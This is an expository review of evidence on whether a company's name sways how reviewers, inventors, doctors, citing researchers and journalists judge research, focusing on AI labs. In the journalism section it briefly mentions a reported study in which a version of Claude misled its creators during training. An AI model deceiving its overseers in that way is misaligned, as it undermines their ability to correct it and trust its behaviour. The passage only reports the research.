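Tomkins and Heavlin both worked at Google, whose papers were among those that benefited. They still recommended, against their employer's interest, that the conference consider hiding authors' names, which would remove the advantage. WSDM switched to double-blind review the next year. In *Understanding Bias in Peer Review*, a 2017 post on Google's research blog, Tomkins and Heavlin suggested that a conference might accept a paper from a famous team and reject the same work from someone else. Their experiment can't confirm this, because it ended before the reviewers' discussions and the final decisions.

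The main criticism of the result is that two blind reviewers give only a rough measure of a paper's quality. At WSDM, their ratings had a correlation of just under 0.4. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, showed how this could create the appearance of bias. Suppose that papers from top companies are better on average, and that the blind ratings capture only part of the difference. Reviewers who see the names will notice some of the rest just by reading the paper. Because the model measures quality only by the blind ratings, these reviewers' extra approval looks like an effect of the company's name. In simulations without any bias, the test used at WSDM could report bias half the time or more, when it should have done so at most 5% of the time.

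Stelmakh and colleagues did not claim that the WSDM reviewers were unbiased. The WSDM experiment is still the most direct evidence about company names in computing, but the true multiplier could be well below 2.10.

### What happened when a conference hid the names

ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, switched from single-blind to double-blind review in 2018. Sun, Barry Danfa and Teplitskiy (2021) analyzed reviews of 5,027 submissions in *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* Scores fell after the switch for papers in the top third by author citations, and did not change significantly for the rest. Between 2018 and 2019, both double-blind years, no group's scores changed significantly.

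Acceptance rates hardly changed, probably because many papers by the best-known authors were good enough to get in anyway. The evidence is also somewhat fragile, because the researchers' first test, which assumed that any effect grows steadily with prestige, found no effect, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out the influence of other changes at the conference. The researchers ranked authors by citations, not employer, so the result concerns fame, which many AI lab researchers share with prominent academics.

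Reviewers disagreed with each other more when they could no longer see the names. Sun and colleagues suggest that a famous name had given them a common cue. If so, some of their earlier agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, since by Goldman's standard, agreement adds evidence only when people judge at least partly independently.

At ICLR, area chairs weigh the reviews and decide which papers to accept, and they showed no general preference for companies. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2020) compared decisions on papers with similar average scores. Having an author at one of the ten top-ranked universities was associated with the same advantage in acceptance as an extra 0.15 points from reviewers. The advantage for the 303 papers from Google and DeepMind was almost exactly zero, although 26 of the 115 area chairs in 2020 worked there. Any advantage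 for Facebook's 110 papers was too small to distinguish from chance.

Microsoft's 92 papers did worse than their scores predicted, by the equivalent of half a point. *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process* (2020), a later version of the same study, reports that the penalty remained after adjusting for the reputation of the last author, usually the senior one. It is hard to see why chairs would object to Microsoft and not to Google. This was not an experiment, so the penalty may have had nothing to do with the company's name, and the average scores may have missed something about the papers.

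Even a small advantage from its authors' employer can decide whether a paper near the cutoff is accepted, though a paper that everyone admires would get in without it. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), another study of ICLR, cites repeat-review experiments suggesting that many marginal decisions would change on a second review.

### The same discovery from a company and a university

After peer review, a scientific claim still has to attract people who might use it. Bikard studied how much attention inventors pay to such claims by comparing paper twins, in which a company and a university reported the same or nearly the same discovery.

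Scientists tend to cite two papers side by side when they think both teams deserve the credit, and Bikard used this habit to find the twins. A program searched 42,106 articles in leading journals for pairs that authors often cited together and always cited next to each other. It found the 39 sets of twins, which contain 90 papers. In one set, Millennium Pharmaceuticals and Rockefeller University each reported that a mutation in the receptor for leptin, a hormone that regulates appetite, explained why certain diabetic mice became obese. Inventors at X-Ceptor, a San Diego company, later cited the Millennium paper in a patent but not Rockefeller's.

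Across 479 patents, this pattern was common. Inventors cited both twins in about 43% of cases. When they did not, they were twice as likely to cite the company's paper, after adjustments for such things as the papers' style. Put together, the chances of a citation are roughly

company paper: 43% + 2/3 of 57% = 81%

academic paper: 43% + 1/3 of 57% = 62%.

Since 62 is about 23% lower than 81, this matches Bikard's main estimate, that inventors were 23% less likely to cite the academic paper.

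The twins were very similar. They came out 2.2 months apart on average, and 24 of the 39 sets appeared back to back in a journal. Ten postdoctoral researchers compared copies without authors' names and found the academic papers somewhat more detailed, but otherwise not significantly different. The gap remained when Bikard left out inventors who had written a paper with one of the authors. It also appeared when the academic paper came from a university such as Harvard or MIT, so it is unlikely that inventors were just favoring famous institutions.

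The design cannot rule out every other explanation. The study controlled for professional connections and distance, but not for how hard each institution promoted its paper. If Millennium's staff presented the mouse result at more industry meetings, inventors might have remembered that paper without caring who wrote it. The sample is also small and comes mainly from the life sciences.

Citations also measure attention more directly than trust. A patent applicant who cites one paper need not add another that reports the same thing, and inventors told Bikard that they cited whichever paper came to mind first. The interviews suggest that trust was also involved. One biotechnology scientist would give a lot of weight to promising data from a competitor but be much more skeptical of the same paper from an academic lab. Another reasoned that an academic succeeds by publishing, while a company succeeds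 only if the drug works, so an error will eventually cost the company money. Neither the interviews nor the citations show whether company papers were more reliable.

Bikard also expected that academic scientists might show the opposite preference and pay more attention to work from universities, but the study had no data to test this.

### Doctors and drug company funding

In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues tested how much a drug study's sponsor matters to doctors, who often have to decide whether to prescribe the sponsor's product. According to NEJM Clinician, 269 internists each read three abstracts about imaginary drugs for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina. The researchers randomly varied the rigor of the trials and the funding statement, which named a drug company, named the National Institutes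 of Health (NIH, the main public funder of medical research in the United States), or was absent.

Compared with no funding statement, company funding lowered the odds of a more confident rating by 29% and the odds of greater willingness to prescribe by 32%. For a doctor with an even chance of giving the more confident rating, that is a drop from 50% to about 42%. The difference was larger when company funding was compared with public funding, with 48% lower odds of greater willingness to prescribe.

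Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2012) reports that the doctors discounted even large, well-designed trials when industry funded them, which troubled the researchers. A trial's rigor still influenced the doctors more than its funding did. Going from medium to high rigor roughly tripled the odds that they would be more willing to prescribe the drug. MDedge's *just say no industry sponsored studies* reports that 76% of the doctors had themselves received industry support.

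The editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published the study, argued that doctors should judge a trial by the quality of the information in its full report. A commentary on the journal's blog, NEJM (2012), replied that doctors were right to be skeptical of company-funded trials. The editor's advice works well against bad methods that readers can see, but less well against selective publication, because readers can't tell from a careful report of one trial whether the company ran three others and withheld them. Since company-funded trials do report favorable results more often, it is defensible to discount even rigorous ones somewhat, though the experiment can't show by how much.

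The "company" version of the abstracts also disclosed the lead author's financial ties to the company, so the doctors may have been reacting to the author's personal stake and not only to the company's money.

Later experiments did not find the same discount. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) used 75 real company-funded trials, all with favorable conclusions, and disguised the drugs and authors. Each of 354 French general practitioners read one abstract, which either gave no funding information, named the company, or named the company and listed the authors' ties to it. Compared with the version that gave no funding information, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 10 was 0.2 points higher when the abstract named the company and 0.4 points lower when it also listed the authors' ties. Neither difference was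 distinguishable from zero, but the researchers had designed the trial to detect only large effects, and their data are compatible with a drop of up to 1.3 points.

Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, sent Dutch psychiatrists an abstract about an invented antipsychotic. The 395 who completed the survey rated its credibility nearly the same on a ten-point scale with company funding (4.64) as without (4.76). They rated it about 0.8 points lower when it reported that the new drug performed better. When asked directly, they agreed strongly that a drug company can influence study results, but they apparently did not apply this belief when rating the abstract.

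The results may conflict because Kesselheim's doctors each read three abstracts, with funding statements that could change from one to the next, which may have drawn their attention to the funding. The French and Dutch doctors each read only one abstract, so they had nothing to compare it with. The studies also differed in the doctors' nationality and specialty and in whether the trials were real or invented, so this explanation is only a guess. If it is right, a company's name will matter more to readers who see company and public research side by side, as someone looking into a scientific dispute might.

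### Members of the public, and the names of AI labs

There is less evidence on lay readers. In *Perceived Conflict of Interest in Health Science Partnerships* (2017), Besley and colleagues asked people to evaluate hypothetical research partnerships on food and health, and varied which organizations took part. Participants rated partnerships lower when they included a food company, even if better-trusted organizations also took part. However, they were judging planned projects rather than the same finished result under two different names.

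Surveys can show what people think of a type of scientist, but not how they would treat a particular claim. In Hubner, Lerner and Shulman's *How the public evaluates various sources of scientific information* (2026), people rated medical doctors highest for credibility and benevolence among six types of source, including academic and industry scientists. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) found in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* that American adults regarded AI scientists less favorably than climate scientists or scientists in general. Their comparison did not separate AI scientists employed by companies such as OpenAI from professors.

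The closest recent experiments on AI research varied the names of universities rather than companies, and their readers were language models, which reviewers increasingly use to help write reviews. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 252 papers submitted to ICLR and attached invented authors from highly ranked or lower-ranked universities. Most comparisons ended in a tie, but when the scores differed, every model favored the highly ranked university more often. For accepted papers, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite gave the higher score to the highly ranked university in 25% of comparisons and to the lower-ranked one in 7%. One generated review called an affiliation with Carnegie Mellon "a good sign".

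*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test in which OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini acted as editor and reviewer for papers from the natural and social sciences. In every field, the model gave papers lower quality scores when they were attributed to Bridgewater State University or California State University, Stanislaus than when the same papers were attributed to Harvard or Stanford. The effect on recommendations to reject was smaller and less certain.

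Both teams used models from early 2025 or before, and neither included a company among the affiliations. Their method would be well suited to testing the effect of a company's name, because a model can read the same paper hundreds of times without remembering it. It could also test whether an AI lab's model favors papers from that lab. These tests would only measure the models' preferences, and human reviewers might behave differently.

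### Why the name helps with some readers and hurts with others

Two of these studies come from the same industry and point in opposite directions. Inventors in the life sciences preferred discoveries from companies, while American doctors marked down trials that drug companies paid for. General attitudes to business can't easily explain both results. A better explanation starts from what a reader can infer from the company's decision to publish. This depends on the ratio

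P(company publishes the claim | claim is true) / P(company publishes the claim | claim is false).

The higher the ratio, the more a reader should believe the claim after seeing it published. Skill raises the ratio because a competent team is less likely to fool itself. A stake in the answer lowers it if the company would publish the claim even if it were false.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a university would publish a finding 60% of the time if it were true and 20% if it were false, a ratio of 3. A company studying how a disease works might also publish a true finding 60% of the time but a false one only 10% of the time, a ratio of 6, because it would lose money by building a drug on an error. When the same company tests a drug it already sells, it might publish a favorable result 90% of the time if it were true and 45% if it were false, a ratio of 2. A reader who started out undecided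 would then be 75% confident in the university's finding, 86% in the company's disease research and 67% in its drug trial.

The studies also differ in how the company was connected to the research. At WSDM, the company was the authors' employer, and Google's name suggests that someone passed a demanding hiring process. In the drug abstracts, the company appeared in a funding statement, which identifies who paid but gives little evidence of the researchers' skill. In Hendriks and colleagues' terms, an employer's name can raise readers' estimates of expertise, whereas a funder's name mostly affects their judgments of integrity and benevolence.

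The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. If doctors reasoned this way, they should have been especially suspicious of company-funded trials in which the company's drug won, but the Dutch psychiatrists doubted favorable results about equally, whoever had paid for the trial. Real readers may therefore react to a company's name more crudely than the ratio suggests. *The present and future of peer review* describes biases in review as highly sensitive to context, and the studies here differ in their readers, their decade and what they measured, as well as in the kind of claim.

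If the explanation is broadly right, an AI lab's name should help a paper on a new training method more than a paper reporting that the lab's own model is safe. A company that adopts a bad training method wastes its own computing budget, but it can profit from an unfounded safety claim, at least for a while. The effect is harder to predict for papers on introspection or consciousness, because it is unclear which answer the company would prefer. An experiment could test this by giving AI researchers the same abstract under a lab's name or a university's, and by varying whether the result favors the lab. It would also need abstracts attributed to little-known companies, to separate the effect of being a company from that of being famous.

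## Are AI company papers cited more, and why?

AI papers from companies are cited more on average than those from universities. The size of the gap depends on the measure, and deference to the company's name is only one of several possible reasons for it. Unlike the first judgments measured in the reviewing experiments, citations build up over years and come from researchers who have found some use for the work.

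Färber and Tampakis (2023), in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications*, compared about 77,000 AI journal and conference papers from 2012 to 2021. Papers by company researchers alone averaged 83.6 citations, joint papers by companies and universities averaged 70, and papers from universities alone averaged about 17. The three groups had almost the same average for papers from 2012. The gap was widest for papers from 2015, when the company average was about 300 and the university average was 21. An earlier study by Hartmann and Henkel, which covered AI conferences from 2004 to 2016, found no clear difference, perhaps because much of that period came before the gap opened.

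### How a few famous papers raise the average

These averages say little about a typical paper. Färber and Tampakis also looked at a smaller sample from five major AI conferences:

| Authors | Papers | Mean citations | Median citations | Most-cited paper | Percentile score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University only | 19,800 | 24.3 | 5 | 42,481 | 1.88 |
| Company only | 1,200 | 80.1 | 5 | 13,138 | 2.11 |
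| Both | 3,300 | 37.6 | 8 | 2,819 | 2.21 |

The company mean is more than three times the university mean, yet the medians are equal. A single highly cited paper can produce this pattern. For example, five hypothetical university papers with 0, 2, 5, 8 and 105 citations would have a median (the middle value) of 5 and a mean of 24. Five company papers with 0, 2, 5, 8 and 385 citations would have the same median but a mean of 80, because their most-cited paper has 280 more citations.

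Something similar happens in the real sample. The most cited company paper contributes about 11 of the 80 points in the company mean. The most cited university paper has three times as many citations but adds only about 2 points to the university mean, because that mean is averaged over many more papers.

The last column of the table limits the influence of such hits. Färber and Tampakis ranked all the papers together by citations and gave each one a value, x, from 1 to 6 according to its position. A group's score is

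R(6) = sum of x × p(x),

where p(x) is the share of the group's papers that have the value x. For a group of papers drawn at random, the calculation is:

| Position among all papers | x | p(x) | x × p(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50th to 75th percentile | 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 75th to 90th percentile | 3 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 90th to 95th percentile | 4 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 95th to 99th percentile | 5 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
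| Top 1% | 6 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 1.91 |

On this scale, a paper with 13,138 citations counts for 6, the same as any other paper in the top 1%. The company papers scored 2.11, which is 0.20 above the random expectation. A random group would gain that much if one paper in ten moved from the bottom half, which scores 1, to the class that scores 3. The advantage is real but much smaller than it appears from the means. It was larger in the full dataset, where company papers scored 2.34 and joint papers 2.67.

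The highly cited papers also came from very few companies. Google's papers received more than half of all citations to company papers in the full dataset. Without Google, the company average fell from 83.6 to 41.3, and without the three leading companies it fell to 24.3, not far above the universities' 17.2. Similarly, reviewers at WSDM favored a few well-known companies rather than companies in general.

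Färber and Tampakis repeated the analysis for electrical engineering and found no lead for company papers. These averaged 7.4 citations, compared with 8.3 for university papers, and their percentile scores were 1.95 and 1.98. So researchers do not prefer company work in every field. Joint company-university papers also led in electrical engineering, which suggests that part of their success in AI comes from collaboration itself.

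### Papers that companies paid for

A company can also pay for research that its own staff did not write. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) looked for company funders in the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. This method can identify a paper by a professor with a Google grant. It may miss a paper by Google's own employees, who often have no outside funder to thank, so the "non-funded" group could well contain some company research.

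The percentages of highly cited papers in their most striking result are not comparable, because each funding group had a different threshold for "highly cited". The percentages are 12% for industry-funded papers, 4% for papers with other funding and 2% for unfunded papers. They match each group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. The h5-index is the largest number h for which h papers from a five-year period have at least h citations each. It was 570 for the 4,801 industry-funded papers (12%) and 893 for the 25,190 papers with other funding (4%). An industry-funded paper therefore needed at least 570 citations to count as highly cited, a paper with other funding 893, and an unfunded paper 380.

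The method also penalizes large groups. Suppose that in any batch of papers, 10% get at least 10 citations and 3% get at least 30. A batch of 100 has an index of 10, so 10% of its papers would count as highly cited. A batch of 1,000 equally good papers has an index of 30, so only 3% would count.

The medians are a fairer comparison. Industry-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, about twice the 44 for papers with other funding, and unfunded papers had a median of 10. Still, the type of funding is a weak predictor of a paper's citations. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 and say that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variance, but the share of variance is the square of the correlation, or about 2%.

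They also propose a Citation Preference Ratio, which compares the citations a group receives with its share of the papers:

ratio = citations to the group / (all citations × the group's share of papers).

The ratio is a group's share of citations divided by its share of papers, so a group that wrote 10% of the papers and received 15% of the citations would have a ratio of 1.5. The ratio for industry-funded papers passed 1 by 2021. Unfunded papers had a higher ratio until 2022, which is hard to reconcile with their low median. "Preference" is also a strong word for this measure, because anything that attracts citations raises the ratio, including better research.

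The study's full title mentions the "greater insularity" of industry-funded research, meaning that such papers tend to cite each other. The effect is small, since the share of their references that went to other industry-funded papers was only 2 percentage points above the average for the three groups. The other two groups cited papers from their own group at rates further above average.

Studies that sort papers by employer find that company teams favor each other's work more than university teams do. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern in conference papers from 1995 to 2020, and *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) reports it too. These results need not conflict with those of studies that sort papers by funding, because a professor with a company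 grant probably reads and cites much as other professors do.

### Whether the cited papers change the field

A paper can collect many citations without changing what other researchers do. The disruption index tries to capture the difference by looking at what later papers cite along with it. In its usual form it is

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c),

where a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the references. If five later papers cite it alone, three cite it with its references and two cite only the references, D is (5 − 3)/10 = 0.2. A high value means that researchers treat the paper as a new starting point and stop citing what came before. A negative value means that they see it as one more step in an existing line of work.

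In *Visibility Is Not Disruption*, a student project from the University of Hong Kong, Chow and Poon applied a five-year version of the disruption index to 399,881 AI articles and preprints from 2010 to 2021. After statistical adjustment, company papers had a 19.3% chance of being in the top tenth of their year for citations, compared with 15.4% for joint papers and 9.4% for university papers. Company and joint papers each had a 7.8% chance of being in the top tenth for disruption, compared with 10.3% for university papers. The gap between company and university papers is much smaller for disruption than for citations, and Chow and Poon warn that the index does not directly measure quality or novelty.

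Liang and colleagues found the opposite. Company papers in their sample had an average disruption index 42% higher than university papers. That figure compares unadjusted averages, which a few extreme papers can raise, whereas Chow and Poon counted how many papers reached the top tenth. The studies also cover different publications, since Liang and colleagues left out journals and preprints. The studies agree on citations, but it is unclear for now whether company or university papers are more disruptive.

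Another way to measure influence is to follow particular ideas. *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited* (Giziński, Kaczyńska et al., 2023) tracked phrases through the abstracts of 166,455 AI papers and calculated a "sticking factor" for each phrase. Among papers that cite at least one paper with the phrase in its abstract, the sticking factor is the share that use the phrase in their own abstracts.

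Across all phrases, the factors for large technology companies and universities did not differ significantly. But the two groups write about partly different topics, so the team also compared the same phrases across groups. In that comparison, a phrase was more likely to spread to a citing paper when the cited paper came from a large technology company than from a university. The measure is rough, since words like "paper" and "results" were also among the most contagious phrases.

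Working for a famous company does not guarantee citations. In the same study, about 61% of papers written solely by large technology companies had no citations from other papers in the dataset, compared with 65% of university papers and 54% of joint ones. In *Large corporations or academia*, a plain-language summary from Warsaw University of Technology, the team suggests that a simple division between universities and Big Tech is too crude, given how well joint papers do.

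### Computing power and data

AI experiments can need very expensive chips, and companies have more of them. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested how far computing resources could explain citations. They searched papers from three language technology conferences for the type and number of graphics chips (GPUs) used, and converted these into a single measure of computing capability. Among 2,194 papers from 2020 to 2023, those with ten times the capability had about 19% more citations, after adjustment for factors such as topic, conference and team size.

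Papers with a company author reported about 85% more capability than other papers, which is a long way from ten times. If the 19% estimate holds, their extra computing power should multiply citations by

1.19^(log₁₀ 1.85) ≈ 1.05,

an increase of 5%. Another of the team's models, which gives more weight to highly cited papers, puts the gain from a tenfold increase at 61%. That would give company papers about 14% more citations. Neither figure comes close to the twofold difference in medians that Gnewuch and Ruas found, though their papers came from a wider range of conferences.

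However, papers report their computing poorly. Only 39% of those that Chen and colleagues collected gave both the type and the number of chips, and the measure ignores how long the chips ran. It probably also misses much of the computing at Google, which designs its own chips. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked researchers who study foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models, what computing they had used. In 46% of the 140 papers where a comparison was possible, the first author had used more GPUs than the paper stated. Hao and colleagues found that citations were only modestly related to the number of GPUs and more strongly related to total computing power.

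Computing power may matter little for most company papers but a great deal for the famous ones, and such averages could miss this difference. Most papers in these samples used a handful of GPUs, while the companies' citation lead depends heavily on a few highly cited papers. A university could not have trained the largest language models, however weak the link between chips and citations is among ordinary papers.

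Färber and Tampakis suggest that private data gives companies a similar advantage. This is plausible, but none of these studies measured how much private data a paper used.

### Papers that people cite as tools

When a paper introduces a program, a dataset or a trained model, people who use it usually cite the paper. The paper on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, had more than 15,000 citations in Färber and Tampakis's data, about a fifth of Google's total. Gnewuch and Ruas give the example of PyTorch, a programming library from Meta. A researcher who cites PyTorch is mostly reporting which software ran the experiment.

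*Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision* (Kotseruba, Papagelis and Tsotsos, 2021) examined 14,686 papers from 2010 to 2019 on computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images. Company papers received an average of 23 citations from other papers in the sample, joint papers 11 and university papers 10. The ten most-cited papers introduced tools that others could use, such as network designs, object-detection methods and image collections. Companies alone wrote two of these ten papers, though only 4% of the sample, and universities alone wrote five.

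Kotseruba and colleagues then checked other explanations. Companies and universities worked on similar topics, so company papers were not just about more popular subjects. Company papers were also less likely to have code available. By the study's totals, about 13% did, compared with 17% of university papers.

Researchers also find references in the papers they read, so an early lead in citations could bring more citations. To test this, Kotseruba and colleagues shuffled the times at which papers first cited company work. If researchers had been copying references from one another, the real order should have shown more signs of influence than the shuffled one, but it showed only slightly more, and only in some years.

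The tool explanation fits the evidence fairly well. It explains why the company lead comes largely from highly cited papers, and why it appeared after 2012, as researchers began building on shared networks and trained models. But none of these studies counted how many citations came from people using a tool, so it is unknown how much of the gap tool use explains.

### Hiring, publicity and the name

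Companies also hire researchers who are already famous. Kotseruba and colleagues ranked computer vision authors by their position in the network of co-authors. Among the top 100, the share with a company affiliation rose from 20% in 2010 to nearly 60% in 2019. These researchers might have been cited just as often at a university.

Liang and colleagues' data allow a partial test. They modeled the logarithm of each paper's citations after three years, using 149,303 papers, and added other factors step by step. The difference between company and university teams changed as follows:

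| Factors in the model | Company lead (log citations) |
|---|---|
| Type of team only | 0.263 |
| Plus team size | 0.197 |
| Plus authors' citation records, career length and year | 0.193 |
| Plus field | 0.184 |

If these are natural logarithms, the lead fell from about 30% more citations to about 20%. Most of that drop came from adjusting for team size. Adjusting for the researchers' own records, measured by h-index, made almost no further difference, perhaps partly because senior researchers on company teams and at universities had similar h-indexes, typically about 23. That adjustment mattered more for joint teams, whose senior researchers had an h-index of about 32.

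Hiring therefore seems to explain little of the citation lead of company-only papers, at least up to 2020. Färber and Tampakis cite a supporting study by Jurowetzki and colleagues, which found that AI researchers' citations initially rose after they moved to a company. Talent alone can't explain why the same person is cited more after moving. But someone who moves to Google gets new colleagues, more chips, a press office and a famous employer all at once, so we can't tell from the rise which of these caused it.

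The evidence on publicity comes from Altmetric attention scores, which are weighted counts of a paper's mentions in news, policy documents, blogs and social media. Färber and Tampakis found an average score of 28.6 for company papers and 12.0 for university papers. The median was 3 for both groups. Only 294 company papers had a score, and one of them scored 3,051. Without that paper, the company average would be about 18.

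Attention scores correlated only weakly with citations, but 11% of company papers were in the top fifth on both measures, compared with 6% of university papers. Publicity may have brought some of these papers to other researchers' attention, or journalists may have chosen papers that researchers already found important. None of these studies recorded which papers the companies promoted and when, so they can't distinguish between the two explanations.

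Deference to the company's name is the hardest explanation to test, because no citation study of this kind can hide the name from the researchers who cite the papers. Google, Microsoft and IBM were already household names in 2012, when company papers had no lead in citations, which is some evidence against a large effect. A famous company could still have gained authority in AI later, as its models succeeded. The company average halves when Google is excluded, which fits this idea but fits the usefulness of BERT equally well.

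In the AI studies, much of the citation lead of company papers remains after adjusting for team size, authors' track records and, roughly, computing power. These studies cannot show how much of the remaining lead comes from useful tools, publicity or the company's name. Bikard's paper twins come closer to isolating the effect of the name, but they are mostly from the life sciences.

### What a citation says about a claim

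Färber and Tampakis conclude that company papers are probably of higher quality than university papers, assuming they are no less plausible or original. This is reasonable for papers that introduce a tool. Thousands of people ran BERT, for example, and would have dropped it if it had not worked.

A citation does not show that the citing paper accepts a contested claim. When Singh and colleagues published their objections to Lindsey's paper on introspection, they added to its citations. Later papers may also cite Lindsey's paper as background, without taking a view on whether Claude can introspect. Giziński and colleagues' sticking factor has the same problem, because critics of "introspection" use the word as often as believers do.

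Contested claims are also a small part of what these studies count. Even among the generative AI papers that Strauss and colleagues classified, only about one in eight dealt with safety and reliability. Citation averages across all of AI mostly reflect engineering work, and a company lead in those averages may not extend to claims about what models are or whether they are safe. Finding out whether researchers accept such claims more readily from a company would require reading the sentences that cite them and separating agreement from dispute.

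## How journalists choose and treat AI company research

Few people outside the field read AI papers, so most learn about a lab's findings from the news. Reporters decide whether to cover the findings, whom to quote and how much doubt to express, often under pressure to publish the same day.

### From company post to news story

News stories about company research usually start with the company, which posts a paper or report on its website and has its press office email reporters, some of whom may have seen the work earlier. In December 2024, TIME had exclusive early access to a paper by Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research about a version of Claude that misled its creators during training. The news site Common Dreams then ran its own story, which credited TIME's exclusive, repeated TIME's phrase "strategically lying" and mentioned that four reviewers had commented on a draft.

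Early access gives a reporter time to read a long paper and ask other scientists about it. But the company can choose which reporter gets early access, and those scientists may not have seen the paper when the reporter calls.

This problem was worse in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI at first withheld the full version because people might misuse it, and one headline read "Brace for the robot apocalypse". According to EFF, a digital rights group, OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model before it released the research. The Next Web quotes the researcher Matt Gardner complaining that reporters had seen the results under an embargo (an agreement not to publish before a set time), while no researcher he knew of had seen the large model. Reporters therefore had hardly anyone to ask for a second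 opinion.

According to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, many machine-learning researchers saw the announcement as a deliberate attempt to create hype, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed its caution. When a company warns about its own product, it can appear to be speaking against its own interest, but the warning can also advertise how powerful the product is.

News outlets often rework each other's stories. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research center at Oxford, interviewed British technology reporters for its 2019 study *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* Some admitted taking quotes from press releases or other outlets' articles, which a tabloid reporter described as "bridging the line with stealing". A scientist who gives one interview can therefore be quoted in many articles, which count as one source by Goldman's standard.

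### Whom journalists quote

*An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study by Brennen and Nielsen, examined eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles dealt with companies' products, announcements or initiatives. Industry accounted for 33% of the sources and academia for 17%.

*UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), the Oxford Internet Institute's press release for this study, misstates the 33% figure. It gives the figure as the share of articles "based on industry sources", but the researchers had counted sources, not articles. A reporter in a hurry would have passed the error on to readers.

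The products in those articles included smartphones, running shoes and sex robots, so the 60% is weak evidence of how journalists treat research. It is also normal to ask a manufacturer about its product. The more worrying finding is that writers rarely questioned whether AI was the best solution to the problem.

A year later, the Reuters Institute took the 150 most-cited AI experts with university email addresses in each of Britain and the United States and counted their mentions in 114 major news outlets from 1980 to September 2019. About 16% of the 300 also had an industry affiliation, and this group received 64.8% of the news mentions but 18.3% of the academic citations.

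| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Scholars with an industry affiliation | 20 of 150 | 29 of 150 |
| Their share of news mentions | 56.6% | 71.9% |
| Their share of citations | 15% | 19.3% |
| Their mentions per person, relative to other scholars | 8.5 times | 10.7 times |
| The same ratio, as estimated by the study's model | 34.6 times | 20.6 times |

The fourth row follows from the first two. In Britain, for example, it is

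(56.6 / 20) / (43.4 / 130) ≈ 8.5.

The last row comes from a negative binomial regression, a model suited to counts, which also controlled for citations, field, career length and gender. The raw ratio is higher in the United States, but the model's estimate is higher in Britain, so neither estimate looks very stable. The researchers warn of "a large degree of uncertainty". Twelve of the 300 scholars had 64.1% of all the mentions, and nine of those twelve had strong industry ties, while more than half of the 300 had no mentions. The estimates could have been far lower if a few of those nine had not had ties to companies.

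Even a precise estimate wouldn't show that working for a company causes more news coverage. Company press offices may get their scientists into the news, but companies also hire people who are already prominent, often in part-time posts that let them keep their university jobs. The Reuters Institute points out that fame could therefore lead to industry affiliation, rather than the reverse. Its count can't separate the two explanations because it pools almost forty years of mentions, some of which may date from before a scholar joined a company. A better test would compare each person's mentions before and after the appointment. Some scholars may also attract both reporters and employers because they explain things well.

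The study found no significant relation between scholars' citation counts and their news mentions. Reporters apparently didn't choose sources by academic standing, though everyone in the sample was highly cited, so differences in citations could make less of a difference.

*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) also found heavy reliance on industry sources, in this case at the *New York Times*. In a sample of articles from January through March 2024, 67% of the people quoted worked in commercial technology, and the other 33% came from government, universities, civil society and elsewhere. The industry share is twice that in the earlier British study, but the two figures don't establish a trend, since they come from different countries and different kinds of outlet. The *Times* sample also included business and legal news, such as the dismissal of a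 lawsuit brought by the social media company X, where one would expect companies to be quoted.

Barakat also found that the newspaper typically quoted company insiders on what a technology can do and called them "experts". Academics and campaigners appeared less often, and the articles usually presented them as skeptics or contrarians, whatever they claimed. One article called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert", and Barakat thinks the word "outside" subtly suggests that the real experts work at companies. That is possible, but journalists also use the word to tell readers that a source has no stake in the product. It would take an experiment to find out how readers interpret it.

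In a broader study, *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) had coders read 1,588 articles published in Swiss, German, British and American newspapers between November 2020 and November 2022. The coders recorded who had put forward each interpretation of AI. Journalists themselves supplied 62.6% of the interpretations, business people 13.4% and scientists 11.5%. Of the interpretations that didn't come from journalists, about 36% came from business people and 31% from scientists, a much narrower gap than in the 2018 study.

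Such counts depend heavily on the method. When Zai and colleagues ran a program on the same body of coverage, politicians ranked first with 32.8%, compared with 3.2% in the hand count. The program counted people and institutions that articles described as doing something, whether or not they had spoken.

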